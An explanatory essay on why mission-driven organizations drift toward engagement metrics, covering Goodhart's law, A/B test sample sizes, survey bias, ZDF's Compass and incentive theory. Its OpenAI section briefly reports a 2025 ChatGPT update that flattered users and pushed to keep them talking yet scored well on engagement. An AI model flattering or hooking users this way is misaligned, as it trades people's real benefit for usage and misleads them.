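# Why Mission-Driven Organizations Still Drift Toward Engagement Metrics

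## What does it mean to drift toward engagement metrics?

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, says in *Our structure* that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent employees a message linking to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

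A target like that can serve the mission, since people cannot benefit from a tool they never open. But use does not guarantee benefit, and organizations whose founders wanted to inform, help or protect people have often ended up making decisions based on use. Metric drift is this gradual replacement of a stated mission by a number that only partly tracks it. It can happen without anyone renouncing the mission. The mission statement stays on the website and staff may go on believing in it, while managers use the number to decide which project gets money or which version of a product goes out.

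### Missions and their stand-ins

A mission is the change that an organization says it exists to bring about. For a charity that teaches adults to read, that change is more adults who can read. Evaluators distinguish between outputs, which are what an organization delivers, and outcomes, which are the changes that the delivery causes. A lesson viewed is an output, and a learner who can now follow a letter from the bank is an outcome. Missions concern outcomes, which are often hard to observe, so managers use a proxy instead, meaning a related quantity that they can measure.

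An engagement metric measures how much people use something. A working metric is the number an organization actually uses to decide what to launch, fund, promote or cancel. A metric can be both, but a charity can count visits for years without the count ever affecting a decision, and a working metric may have nothing to do with usage.

An engagement metric can be a proxy for different goals. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 to weigh a project's effect on revenue rather than chase "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". Brockman was treating the user count as a proxy for revenue. Treating it as a proxy for benefit also requires a second step, because using a product doesn't necessarily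 make people better off.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people or systems gain by raising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to guide policy by measures of the money supply, each picking the measure with the steadiest relationship to national income, and hence to inflation. Many of those relationships then broke down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The remark was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular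 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

As Steele explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999), Goodhart's law is about real relationships that depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. For example, satisfied users might really come back more often, but that relationship could stop holding once a company starts designing for return visits.

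Choosing by a proxy can mislead even without any such redesign or cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the simplest case as M = G + noise, where G is the true goal and M is the measure. Choosing the option with the highest M favors high noise as well as high G, so G will on average be lower than M suggested. This happens with any inexact proxy. A return rate, for example, reflects habit, loneliness and unsolved problems as well as usefulness. Unsolved problems are worse than noise because they raise the return rate when the service fails.

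### What engagement metrics count

Reach is the number or share of people who use a service at least once in a given period. Product companies usually measure it by counting active users, the different people who use a product in a day, a week or a month. The count depends heavily on the period and on what qualifies as use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines an active user as someone who sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month, and its count excludes people under 18.

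Counting users over different periods can make one milestone look like two. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced at the end of July that it had passed a billion "active users", after reaching 900 million weekly users in late February. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI did not specify whether the new figure was weekly or monthly. Someone who opens the app once in May counts as a monthly user for May but as a weekly user in only one week, so the monthly count is never smaller than the weekly one.

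Retention, or the return rate, is the share of users who come back after a set time. Reach can rise while retention falls, for instance when a publicity campaign brings in many people who try the service only once. Time spent is a separate measure. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and also that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". These positions are compatible, since someone who sorts out a lab result in three minutes and comes back a week later with another question spends little time in the product but still counts as retained.

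Expressed approval covers ratings, thumbs up and choices between two answers. Unlike the other measures, it records some sort of judgment by the user, though often only of how an answer felt at the time. Approval doesn't always match how often users return, and login counts alone don't show when the two differ. Rijo's *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (2026) describes an internal memo, cited by the reporter Jeff Horwitz, which said that users of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, distrusted the company but kept logging in.

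### A test for drift

Much of the time, the same choice raises engagement and serves the mission. A clearer leaflet, for example, finds more readers and also informs them better. Drift is visible only when the choice that would raise engagement differs from the one that careful judgment suggests would better serve the mission. If the people in charge repeatedly choose engagement in those cases, it is the metric they actually work by.

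OpenAI faced such a case in April 2025, when it was running an A/B test on candidate updates to ChatGPT. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behavior. Users preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought this candidate flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI released it anyway, then decided within two days to withdraw it after users complained. By the test for drift, OpenAI put engagement figures first at launch. But one launch is weak evidence of a habit, and the candidate had also done well on evaluations of intelligence and safety. The case does show that user approval and return visits can rise together while the product gets worse, so a rise in both is weak evidence that the product has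 improved.

The test works only if somebody has formed a judgment about the mission and is in a position to voice it. Where nobody has that job, no disagreement comes up, and an organization that has drifted completely can look the same as one that has not drifted at all.

An organization can want many users without drifting toward engagement metrics. It may decide, openly and in advance, that wide access is part of its purpose. OpenAI makes this kind of argument for advertising in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, which says that ads help keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. People can dispute that choice because the company has stated it. But a commitment to access only justifies counting the people a service reaches, not counting their minutes or valuing someone who comes every day above someone who comes when something is wrong.

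The commitment also has to match the rest of the mission. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. A rival that achieved this with OpenAI's help would advance the mission even if it took half of ChatGPT's users.

Reporting usage is not drift either. Funders and researchers have good reasons to ask how many people a service reaches, and publishing a figure doesn't by itself change any decisions. Setting a target goes further than reporting. Palazzolo and Drew write in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that OpenAI's leaders hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. But even a target becomes a working metric only if it changes what people do.

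Loose wording in a usage report can still make drift easier. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. It introduced this and similar findings as a picture of how people use AI, "in other words how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". The figures cover messages, tasks, regions, languages and the likely gender of users, but none of them measures whether anyone is better off. Many users probably are, but OpenAI's "in other words" equates an output (use) with an outcome (benefit) without evidence.

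### A worked example

Suppose an organization that advises people on problems such as rent arrears or refused benefit claims tests two versions of its service. The figures are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People served | 100 | 100 |
| Problems solved at the first visit | 80 | 50 |
| People who return | 20 | 50 |

A manager who goes by return rate keeps B, at 50% against 20%, even though A solved 30 more problems and serves the mission better. If the service records only returns, nobody will notice the mistake, and B will look like the version people value more.

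The table does not show which people came back. In both versions, the number who returned equals the number whose problem went unsolved, so they may be the same people trying again. If so, the return rate is a failure rate, and choosing the version with the higher rate means choosing the one that fails more often.

B's users may return with new problems because they were satisfied the first time. If the rates never change, A's visits run 100, 20, 4 and so on, for a total of 125, while B's run 100, 50, 25 and so on, for a total of 200. A solves 80% of its 125 problems and B solves 50% of its 200, so each solves 100. B eventually matches A on solved problems but never exceeds it, and takes 75 more visits. B could be the better service only because of something the table doesn't show. Perhaps A's users got an answer but disliked the way they got it, and later kept a more serious problem to themselves.

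The service could find out by gathering information that even a precise return rate doesn't contain. It could ask people who return whether they have come about the same problem or a new one. It could also call some of those who stayed away, who under A are 80 of every 100 people, to learn whether they had what they needed or had given up. A check three months later would show whether the solutions held, since "solved" may mean only that an adviser closed the file, which is an output. Assigning people to the two versions at random would guard against B having drawn the harder cases.

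In the Gresham College lecture *The Perverse and the Reverse*, the speaker recalls a financial services helpline that tied agents' bonuses to a target for minutes per query. The agents quickly learned to hit the target fairly accurately. The helpline's managers wanted efficiency, whereas a company that values time spent wants the minutes to increase. In both cases, the length of a call doesn't show whether the caller got help.

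### Broadcasters, nonprofits and AI labs

Public broadcasters, nonprofits and AI labs with a public-interest mission don't exist chiefly to maximize use, and none has a sales figure that captures its purpose. A shoe shop can roughly measure its success by how many shoes it sells. A broadcaster funded by a licence fee has no equivalent number, and neither does a charity whose donors pay for a service that other people use.

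AI labs fit this group less neatly because they have sales. OpenAI's operating company is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, and the law requires it to advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in the company. Its revenue still measures only what customers will pay for, while its mission extends to people who will never be customers. Yildirim wrote in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (2026) that the company had prized user growth above other metrics before Brockman's memo put "time-discounted revenue", the present value of expected future revenue, first. Revenue is not an engagement metric, so a lab can stop steering by usage without getting any closer to steering by its mission. A broadcaster funded by a licence fee faces no really comparable commercial pressure, so a pattern found at one kind of organization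 needs separate evidence at the other.

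## Why is usage easier to measure than a mission?

The advice service in the worked example would know at once that a client had come back, but would have to track people down months later to learn whether its help had lasted. The gap is wider online, because a website or chatbot has to receive a request to answer it, and the operator only has to keep the record. Usage figures therefore cover every user and every item from the first day.

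*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used both kinds of evidence to examine how talking to ChatGPT relates to loneliness, social life and emotional dependence. Software classified more than 3 million logged conversations for signs of emotion without anyone reading them. A pop-up questionnaire drew 4,076 replies. For a randomized trial, the team recruited 2,539 people, gave them special accounts and offered them $100 for finishing. After 28 days, 981 had finished, and the researchers warned that 28 days might be too short for well-being to change measurably. They describe log data as "free for platform owners" and trials as "expensive". Storing and analyzing logs does cost some money, but a company would keep most of them anyway for billing and repairs.

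Usage also comes in units that can be added together. Ten minutes of a quiz show and ten minutes of a documentary about pensions make twenty minutes of viewing, so a manager can rank every program by minutes viewed. Minutes are easy to add because they leave out what viewers got from the programs, and nobody knows how to add one viewer's better understanding of pensions to another viewer's cheerful evening.

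### Decisions that can't wait

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes how large technology companies usually decide what to launch. A team builds something, tries it on a small share of users for one or two weeks, and takes the figures to a review. Faster answers let the team try more ideas, so *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) requires that an experiment's metrics be "measurable in the short term". That is reasonable for experiments, but it rules out any outcome that takes a year to appear, however important it is.

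Two weeks can be too short to measure even usage. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers evidence from people who work on large online platforms. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen relative to a group still on the old ranking. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, a team that decided within the first few weeks would have chosen the version that did worse in the long run by the company's own measure.

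Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. They found that the more sensitive a metric was, the weaker its link tended to be to the "north star", the number a company treats as its main long-term goal. They measured sensitivity by how often a metric showed a clear change in a short test, and the link by how well that change matched the north star's later movement. By combining metrics, they found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and still moved in the same direction.

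The researchers could build a good fast proxy only because the north star was itself a logged number, so they could check each candidate against it. A broadcaster whose goal is a better-informed public has no such record.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose half of a service's users come back within a month, and a new version might raise that to 50.5%. An A/B test can find out, but only with enough users to tell a real change from chance. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule of thumb, which for a yes-or-no result comes to:

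n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of users in each of the two groups, p is the starting rate (0.5), and d is the smallest change the test should be able to detect (0.005, or half a percentage point). The term p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how much users differ.

The 16 comes from two choices about error. If the versions are really the same, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time, which requires a threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If there is a change of size d, the test should detect it 80% of the time (80% power), which adds another 0.84, for a total of 2.8. The formula squares that total, then doubles the result because chance affects both groups, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

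With these numbers, n is 16 × 0.25 / 0.000025, or 160,000 users per group. Because the formula squares d, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people.

Half a point is a 1% improvement on the starting rate, and Kohavi and colleagues say that real product changes typically have smaller effects. An earlier study with 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with roughly 2 to 3 million users each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Even these sites had too few users to measure an effect on purchases. Changes in rare events take larger samples to detect, and many outcomes that charities care about, such as an avoided eviction, are rare. Detecting a 1% relative change in something that happens to 2% of users takes about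 7.8 million users per group.

The logs already contain the 160,000 results per group needed to measure return visits, but the service has to ask users whether their problems were solved. If the share who say yes also starts at 50%, and 2% of users answer, the service must expose 160,000 / 0.02 users to each version, or 8 million per group and 16 million in all. Even 2% may be optimistic. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for surveys inside LinkedIn's mobile apps, which would raise the requirement to nearly 27 million per group.

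ChatGPT has enough users for that, but a charity doesn't. By the same formula, a charity with 10,000 users in each group can use its logs to detect a change of 2 percentage points in the return rate. If 2% of those users answer a survey, the charity gets 200 replies per group, enough to reliably detect only a change of about 14 points. A new version could therefore make the service considerably better at solving problems without the survey showing it, while the logs would show a much smaller change in visits.

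### The people who don't reply

These figures assume that the people who answer are like the people who don't. Duan and colleagues give a formula for the error when they differ:

bias = (1 − r)(μₙ − μᵣ)

Here r is the reply rate, μᵣ is the average answer of those who replied, and μₙ is the average answer the others would have given. Suppose 70% of those who reply say their problem was solved, and 50% of those who don't would have said so. At a 2% reply rate, the bias is 0.98 × (50 − 70), or −19.6 points, so the true figure is 50.4% when the survey shows 70%. That error is about forty times the half-point change the test was meant to detect.

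Sending more invitations doesn't help, because the number of people surveyed isn't in the formula. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives an example from India in 2021. A survey with a median sample of 25,000 overestimated the share of adults who had received a first Covid vaccine dose, with an average error of 37%. A carefully designed survey of about 2,700 people had an average error of 14%.

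In an A/B test, much of this bias cancels out if the same sorts of people answer under both versions, but often they don't. Duan and colleagues point out that users who dislike a change are more likely to respond to a survey in the new version than in the old one. On LinkedIn, 0.96% of active job seekers replied, compared with 0.16% of other members, and the two groups' scores for how likely they were to recommend the product differed by 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Reweighting the replies to match the membership lowered the American score by about 6.5 points. But a company can reweight only by traits it knows about, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much bias was left.

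Surveying members can also hurt the usage figures. Duan and colleagues compared LinkedIn members who saw surveys with members who didn't, and found that surveys consistently lowered business metrics in the short term, though the effect faded if LinkedIn left enough time between surveys. A team that checks usage every week will notice the drop before it has enough replies to learn anything from the survey.

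Surveys can still be useful. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) notes that they yield "orders of magnitude less data" than logs, and suggests a more limited use for them, which is to check whether the changes that raise engagement tend to make people describe their time on the platform more or less favorably. A company with too few replies to judge one launch might still have enough to tell that it is relying on the wrong metric.

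### Finding the cause

A log ties each click to one item and one version of a product, whereas loneliness or a grasp of politics has many causes, most of them outside any product. In a preliminary look at nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most signs of emotion turned up 3 to 10 times as often when people spoke aloud as when they typed. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text in a trial, they found no clear evidence of such a difference. This suggests that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, rather than voice making them emotional.

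On average, the trial's participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks than at the start, and they also socialized less. All of them had used ChatGPT, so there was no way to tell whether the chatbot had caused either change.

Large platforms have had the same trouble with far more people. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy" to guide everyday product decisions. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had a major ranking change with a group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being.

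Noise is not a good explanation for that last result. If the two groups were equal in size, a survey that large would probably have detected a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, so any effect on the average user was very small. A vulnerable minority could still have been seriously affected without changing the average much.

Narrower outcomes are easier to measure. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being did not change. Cunningham and colleagues quote one platform's summary that "a narrow scope works." An organization that can state its mission in specific terms, such as fewer strangers contacting teenagers, has a much better chance of measuring it than one that promises to improve people's lives.

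### The ZDF-Compass

Public broadcasters can rarely be that specific. ZDF, a German public broadcaster with a budget of about €2.6 billion in 2025, has tried to measure its wider purposes alongside its viewing figures. It built a system called the ZDF-Compass, largely because German law requires it to report every two years on the quality of its services as well as their quantity. *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?* (Riemann, 2025) examines the system using nine documents and seven interviews held between February and April 2024, six with ZDF managers and specialists and one with an outside expert.

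| Level | What ZDF looks at | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Watch time, reach, market share, views | Mostly automatic records and audience measurement firms |
| Quality | Trust, diversity, accessibility, relevance to society | Surveys, awards, media monitoring, internal statistics |
| Impact | Whether programs inform, educate, entertain, advise or convey culture | Surveys |
| Acceptance | Personal and public value, and whether ZDF is worth its €4.69 of the monthly fee | Surveys |

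Usage is one of the Compass's four levels and formally ranks no higher than the others. But it is the only level where ZDF decided which indicators matter most, which are watch time and reach. Riemann found no weights between the levels, so the Compass doesn't show whether a program that gains trust but loses viewers is doing better or worse overall.

ZDF then began testing a version for individual programs. Each editorial team agrees with management on a main purpose, such as informing or entertaining, and on the usage figures that suit it. The pilot left out the quality level to keep things simple and because the data were lacking. One manager expected editorial conversations to go on much as before: "Our show didn't perform today. Didn't get good numbers."

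Suppose viewing figures arrive every morning and trust survey results twice a year. On almost any day when a team meets, the only new number is about viewing. It is also the only number about last night's episode, and an editor can't use a survey of trust in ZDF as a whole to decide what to change. When two indicators conflict and there is no rule for which takes priority, people tend to follow the one that is recent and precise. This can happen even where nobody's bonus or promotion depends on the figures.

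Giving usage and quality equal weight would help little if usage scores vary much more than quality scores. Suppose one program scores 80 for usage and 70 for quality, while another scores 50 and 72. The first averages 75 and the second 61, so the more popular program ranks well ahead despite its slightly lower quality score. Quality scores from surveys may well differ little between programs from the same broadcaster, while audience sizes differ enormously. If so, usage determines the ranking even when it officially counts for half or less. To prevent that, ZDF would have to rescale the scores so that both have a similar spread, but this could make tiny and possibly accidental survey differences count too much.

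The managers had a good answer to the complaint that the Compass relies too heavily on its audience. One interviewee recalled the older attitude at public broadcasters as "if we do this, then it's already quality", and called the move to users' judgments a culture shock. Broadcasters have an interest in believing their own programs are good, and viewers are an obvious check on that belief. Fixed goals also stop a department from picking whichever figure has just gone up.

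But that is an argument for asking viewers what they think, not for treating watch time as decisive. Viewers are also badly placed to judge some things. Someone can sincerely agree that ZDF helps them understand the world and still have misunderstood the news, and no individual can see whether a broadcaster is holding a society together. ARD, ZDF's domestic competitor, relies more on analyzing the programs themselves, which avoids this problem but leaves the judgment to professionals again.

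Riemann's study covers one broadcaster, and its interviews were mainly with people building or managing the system. No rank-and-file editors took part, and the Compass for individual programs was still a pilot. The claim that usage figures will keep their influence is therefore partly the managers' own forecast, and the study can't show whether any program changed as a result.

The media researcher Sascha Hölig spent two years advising the council that supervises ZDF. In Leibniz-HBI's *Sascha Hölig on His Work on ZDF's Self-Regulation Declaration* (2026), he says that the Compass produced so many key figures that it was sometimes hard to keep track of what each one meant. He also found its measures of trust too general, since trust depends on which facts journalists select and how they interpret them, as well as on whether the facts are right. His remarks suggest that adding indicators creates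 a new difficulty, because a council that can't tell what many of them mean may rely on the few that everybody understands. The remarks don't show that usage took priority at ZDF.

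## How do incentives turn a convenient measure into the goal?

A daily viewing figure influences staff more when their pay depends on it, because they then have a reason to raise it even when they know it is a poor guide to the mission. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hoped for good teaching but rewarded publications. Orphanages existed to place children in good homes, but a director's budget, staff and prestige all grew with the number of children still living there. Kerr suggested that this helped explain why adoption rules were so hard to satisfy. An orphanage's head count, like the advice service's return rate, goes up when the organization fails at its mission.

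Kerr's evidence was mostly anecdotal, and the article gives no method for deciding how strong a reward should be. Economists took up that question in the 1990s.

### Workers with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks better than others. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers can spend time on the basic skills that the tests cover, or on curiosity, writing and speaking, which the tests don't cover. The bonus raises the reward only for teaching the tested skills, so even an honest, hardworking teacher would shift time toward them. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers.

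How large should the bonus be? If the employer can't measure the second task at all, it should be proportional to:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much more tiring extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets more tiring as the worker does more of it. The full formula also reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy, because workers dislike unpredictable pay.

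When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. It can even be right to penalize a measured task that has some value, if it takes enough time from more valuable work. When one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. A charity that rewards its web team for visits might get this benefit if the clearer pages that attract visitors also save advisers from repeatedly explaining the same form. A usage bonus can therefore help one team and hurt another in the same organization.

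Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus can be zero. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it, or at least don't mind it. Imagine a charity adviser who willingly works 35 hours a week and doesn't care how the hours are divided. On a fixed salary, the charity can ask for 20 hours on difficult cases and 15 on quick inquiries, and the adviser will agree. If the charity adds even a small payment for each inquiry answered, the adviser can earn more by moving hours away from difficult cases and has no reason not to, so all 35 hours go to inquiries. If the difficult cases are essential, the charity does best with no bonus, even if the adviser doesn't mind unpredictable pay.

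The result is so extreme because the adviser is indifferent between the tasks and can swap hours freely. An adviser who cared about the difficult cases would keep some of them. The general lesson holds under weaker assumptions. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete with it. In this theory, a fixed salary at a public broadcaster can be the best available way to protect work that nobody knows how to measure, even though it may look like a lack of ambition.

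Some evidence from ordinary businesses fits the theory. At McDonald's and Burger King, franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees have a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, whereas a salaried manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. They also note that freelance writers may earn by the word, while staff reporters at the same publication get a salary. Employers in these examples behave as the theory predicts, but the examples don't show what would have happened if a company-owned restaurant or a newsroom had offered a strong bonus.

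### A bonus on a distorted measure

The adviser's two tasks were both useful, but staff can often raise engagement metrics by doing things that have no value for the mission. The economist George Baker examined this additional problem in a 2002 paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. A measure is risky for workers if it moves for reasons they can't control, such as bad weather on the day of a broadcast. It is distorted if the actions that raise it differ from the actions that create value. Collecting more data can reduce the effect of bad weather but won't correct a distortion.

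*Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) presents a two-action model of the problem. In an invented example, the team behind a charity's advice app can do useful work, a, or build hooks, h, such as streaks and alerts that only increase use.

- The value for the mission is 3a.
- The measure of use is a + 2h, so hooks raise it twice as much as useful work does.
- The cost of the team's effort is (a² + h²)/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last.

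The charity pays a bonus of b for each unit of measured use. The team then chooses a and h to maximize b(a + 2h) − (a² + h²)/2. One more unit of useful work earns b and costs a, so the team stops at a = b. One more unit of hooks earns 2b and costs h, so the team stops at h = 2b. The net value (mission value minus the cost of effort) is 3b − (b² + 4b²)/2, or 3b − 2.5b².

| Bonus rate | Useful work | Hooks | Measured use | Net value |
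|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | −1.125 |
| Useful work rewarded directly | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

The best bonus rate is 0.6, which yields a net value of 0.9. If the charity could reward useful work directly, the net value would be 4.5. Measured use is 3 in both cases, so a director looking only at the usage chart couldn't tell them apart. Raising the bonus from 0.6 to 1.5 increases measured use from 3 to 7.5, but the charity then loses more than it gains.

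Gibbons and Kaplan give the general formula for the best rate:

b* = (‖f‖ / ‖g‖) × cos θ

Here f lists what each action adds to the mission, (3, 0), and g lists what each adds to the measure, (1, 2). If each list is drawn as an arrow, the double bars stand for its length and θ is the angle between the two. The lengths are 3 and √5, and the angle is about 63 degrees, with a cosine of 1/√5, which gives 0.6 again. The cosine reflects the distortion. It is 1 when the same mix of actions raises both the measure and the mission, and 0 when raising the measure has no net effect on the mission.

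Hooks are fairly harmless in this example. They waste the team's effort, but useful work still rises with the bonus. If each unit of hooks also did 1 unit of harm to users, the best bonus rate would fall to 0.2 and the net value to 0.1. At 1.5 units of harm per unit of hooks, the best bonus rate would be zero.

A rule against hooks would help far more than a carefully chosen rate. With h held at zero, the measure is simply a, the best rate is 3, and the charity gets the full 4.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue more generally that employers can use restrictions in place of incentives when they can't measure performance well. But someone has to recognize a hook to enforce the rule, and an alert reminding a user to finish a benefit claim might be a hook or the most useful thing the app does that week.

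Measuring approval instead of usage doesn't remove the distortion either. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) points out that customers can rate only what they notice right away, even though ratings affect bonuses and hiring. It asks whether surveys lead employees to favor visible friendliness over technical quality, which customers find harder to judge. If they do, friendliness would count for more in g than in f in the example.

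The charity could also drop the formula and let a manager judge the work. A manager may see that an adviser handled a case well even though no auditor could verify it. Gibbons and Kaplan explain that a bonus based on such a judgment depends on a continuing relationship, because staff need to believe the manager will pay. If either side puts too little weight on the future, the manager can credibly promise only a smaller bonus.

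### What committed staff change

This simple version leaves out intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do the work for its own sake. The team in the example does nothing without a bonus, which describes most charities poorly.

Suppose instead that each unit of useful work is worth 2 to the staff, on top of any bonus. They now choose a = b + 2. With no bonus, the net value is 4, not counting the staff's own satisfaction. The best bonus rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises the net value only to 4.1, so a mission-driven organization has much less to gain from a usage bonus than a company whose staff work only for money.

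Committed staff do more useful work than the original team, but they still build 2b units of hooks because the bonus pays them to. At a bonus rate of 1.5, they build 3 units, and the net value is −0.125. Staff who disliked hooks would build fewer, provided they could tell which features were hooks.

In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) model a manager who divides a fixed budget between two goals, one measured well and one measured badly. They find that the employer should hire a manager who cares more about the badly measured goal than the employer does. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the well-measured goal and rely on the manager's commitment to keep the other from being neglected. They argue that a gap between an organization's stated goals and its bonuses can therefore be a sensible design, though people often see it as window dressing or mission drift.

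That seems to conflict with the advice app, where the best bonus was smaller when staff were committed. But the managers in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model know things their employer doesn't, such as which projects will pay off, and a strong bonus gets them to act on that knowledge. Their model also measures each goal separately, whereas the app's single measure combines useful work with hooks. A large usage bonus makes more sense for a manager with discretion over a budget than for a team whose easiest way to raise usage is to add another alert.

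So a usage bonus at a charity doesn't prove that the charity has drifted. But the bonus works as intended only if the charity keeps managers who partly resist it. If the charity promotes the people with the best usage figures, it may gradually replace those managers. Chaigneau and Sahuguet also predict that better measurement of a goal will shift an organization's culture away from that goal, because the employer has less need to hire people who care about it. Their model can account for known patterns in executive pay, research universities and health care, but they have not tested it on usage targets in mission-driven organizations.

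### Mistaking the measure for the mission

The app team knows that hooks are useless but builds them because they pay. In surrogation, by contrast, people come to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of someone who makes step count the sole measure of well-being and neglects nutrition, posture and mental health. A manager who makes this mistake with usage may keep chasing it after the bonus is gone and sincerely describe the result as progress on the mission.

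Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on whether pay encourages surrogation. Surrogation was more common when pay was based on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it was based on several measures of the same goal. They had predicted this from research showing that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge whether customers are satisfied might just look up the survey score. That substitution is harder to make when several scores disagree, because the manager has to think about what they are all supposed to measure.

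Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested pay and culture together. Eighty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, stood in for managers and made decisions about a short business case. Akinyele randomly assigned them to fixed or performance pay, and to a company with a controlling or flexible culture. People on performance pay showed significantly more surrogation, but culture made no detectable difference.

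The finding about culture is weak. If half the participants read about each culture, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is √(16/40), or about 0.63 standard deviations, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. That is a large effect, and reading a description of a culture is much less powerful than working in one for years. The finding about pay leaves some doubt about what participants were thinking, because their earnings depended partly on their decisions. Some who favored the measure may have understood the strategy but wanted the money.

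Akinyele recounts that Choi, Hecht and Tayler returned to the subject in 2013 and asked whether involving managers in strategy would reduce surrogation. It did for managers who chose the strategy, but not for those who only deliberated about it.

This complicates a popular piece of management advice. Gibbons and Kaplan suggest that staff who develop their own measures may do better than staff who receive superior ones from outside, because the long discussions build agreement about what the measures are for. They quote Brian Baker, an executive at the oil company Mobil, who said that a competitor could take the company's scorecard "and it wouldn't work". They call this argument speculative, and the 2013 experiment gives some reason to doubt that discussion produces the benefit. Both claims could still be true, since a short exercise is very different from months of argument among colleagues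 running a real business, and choosing a strategy differs from choosing a measure. If a charity consults its staff about a dashboard only after the board has settled everything, the consultation probably won't do much to stop the measures from becoming the goal.

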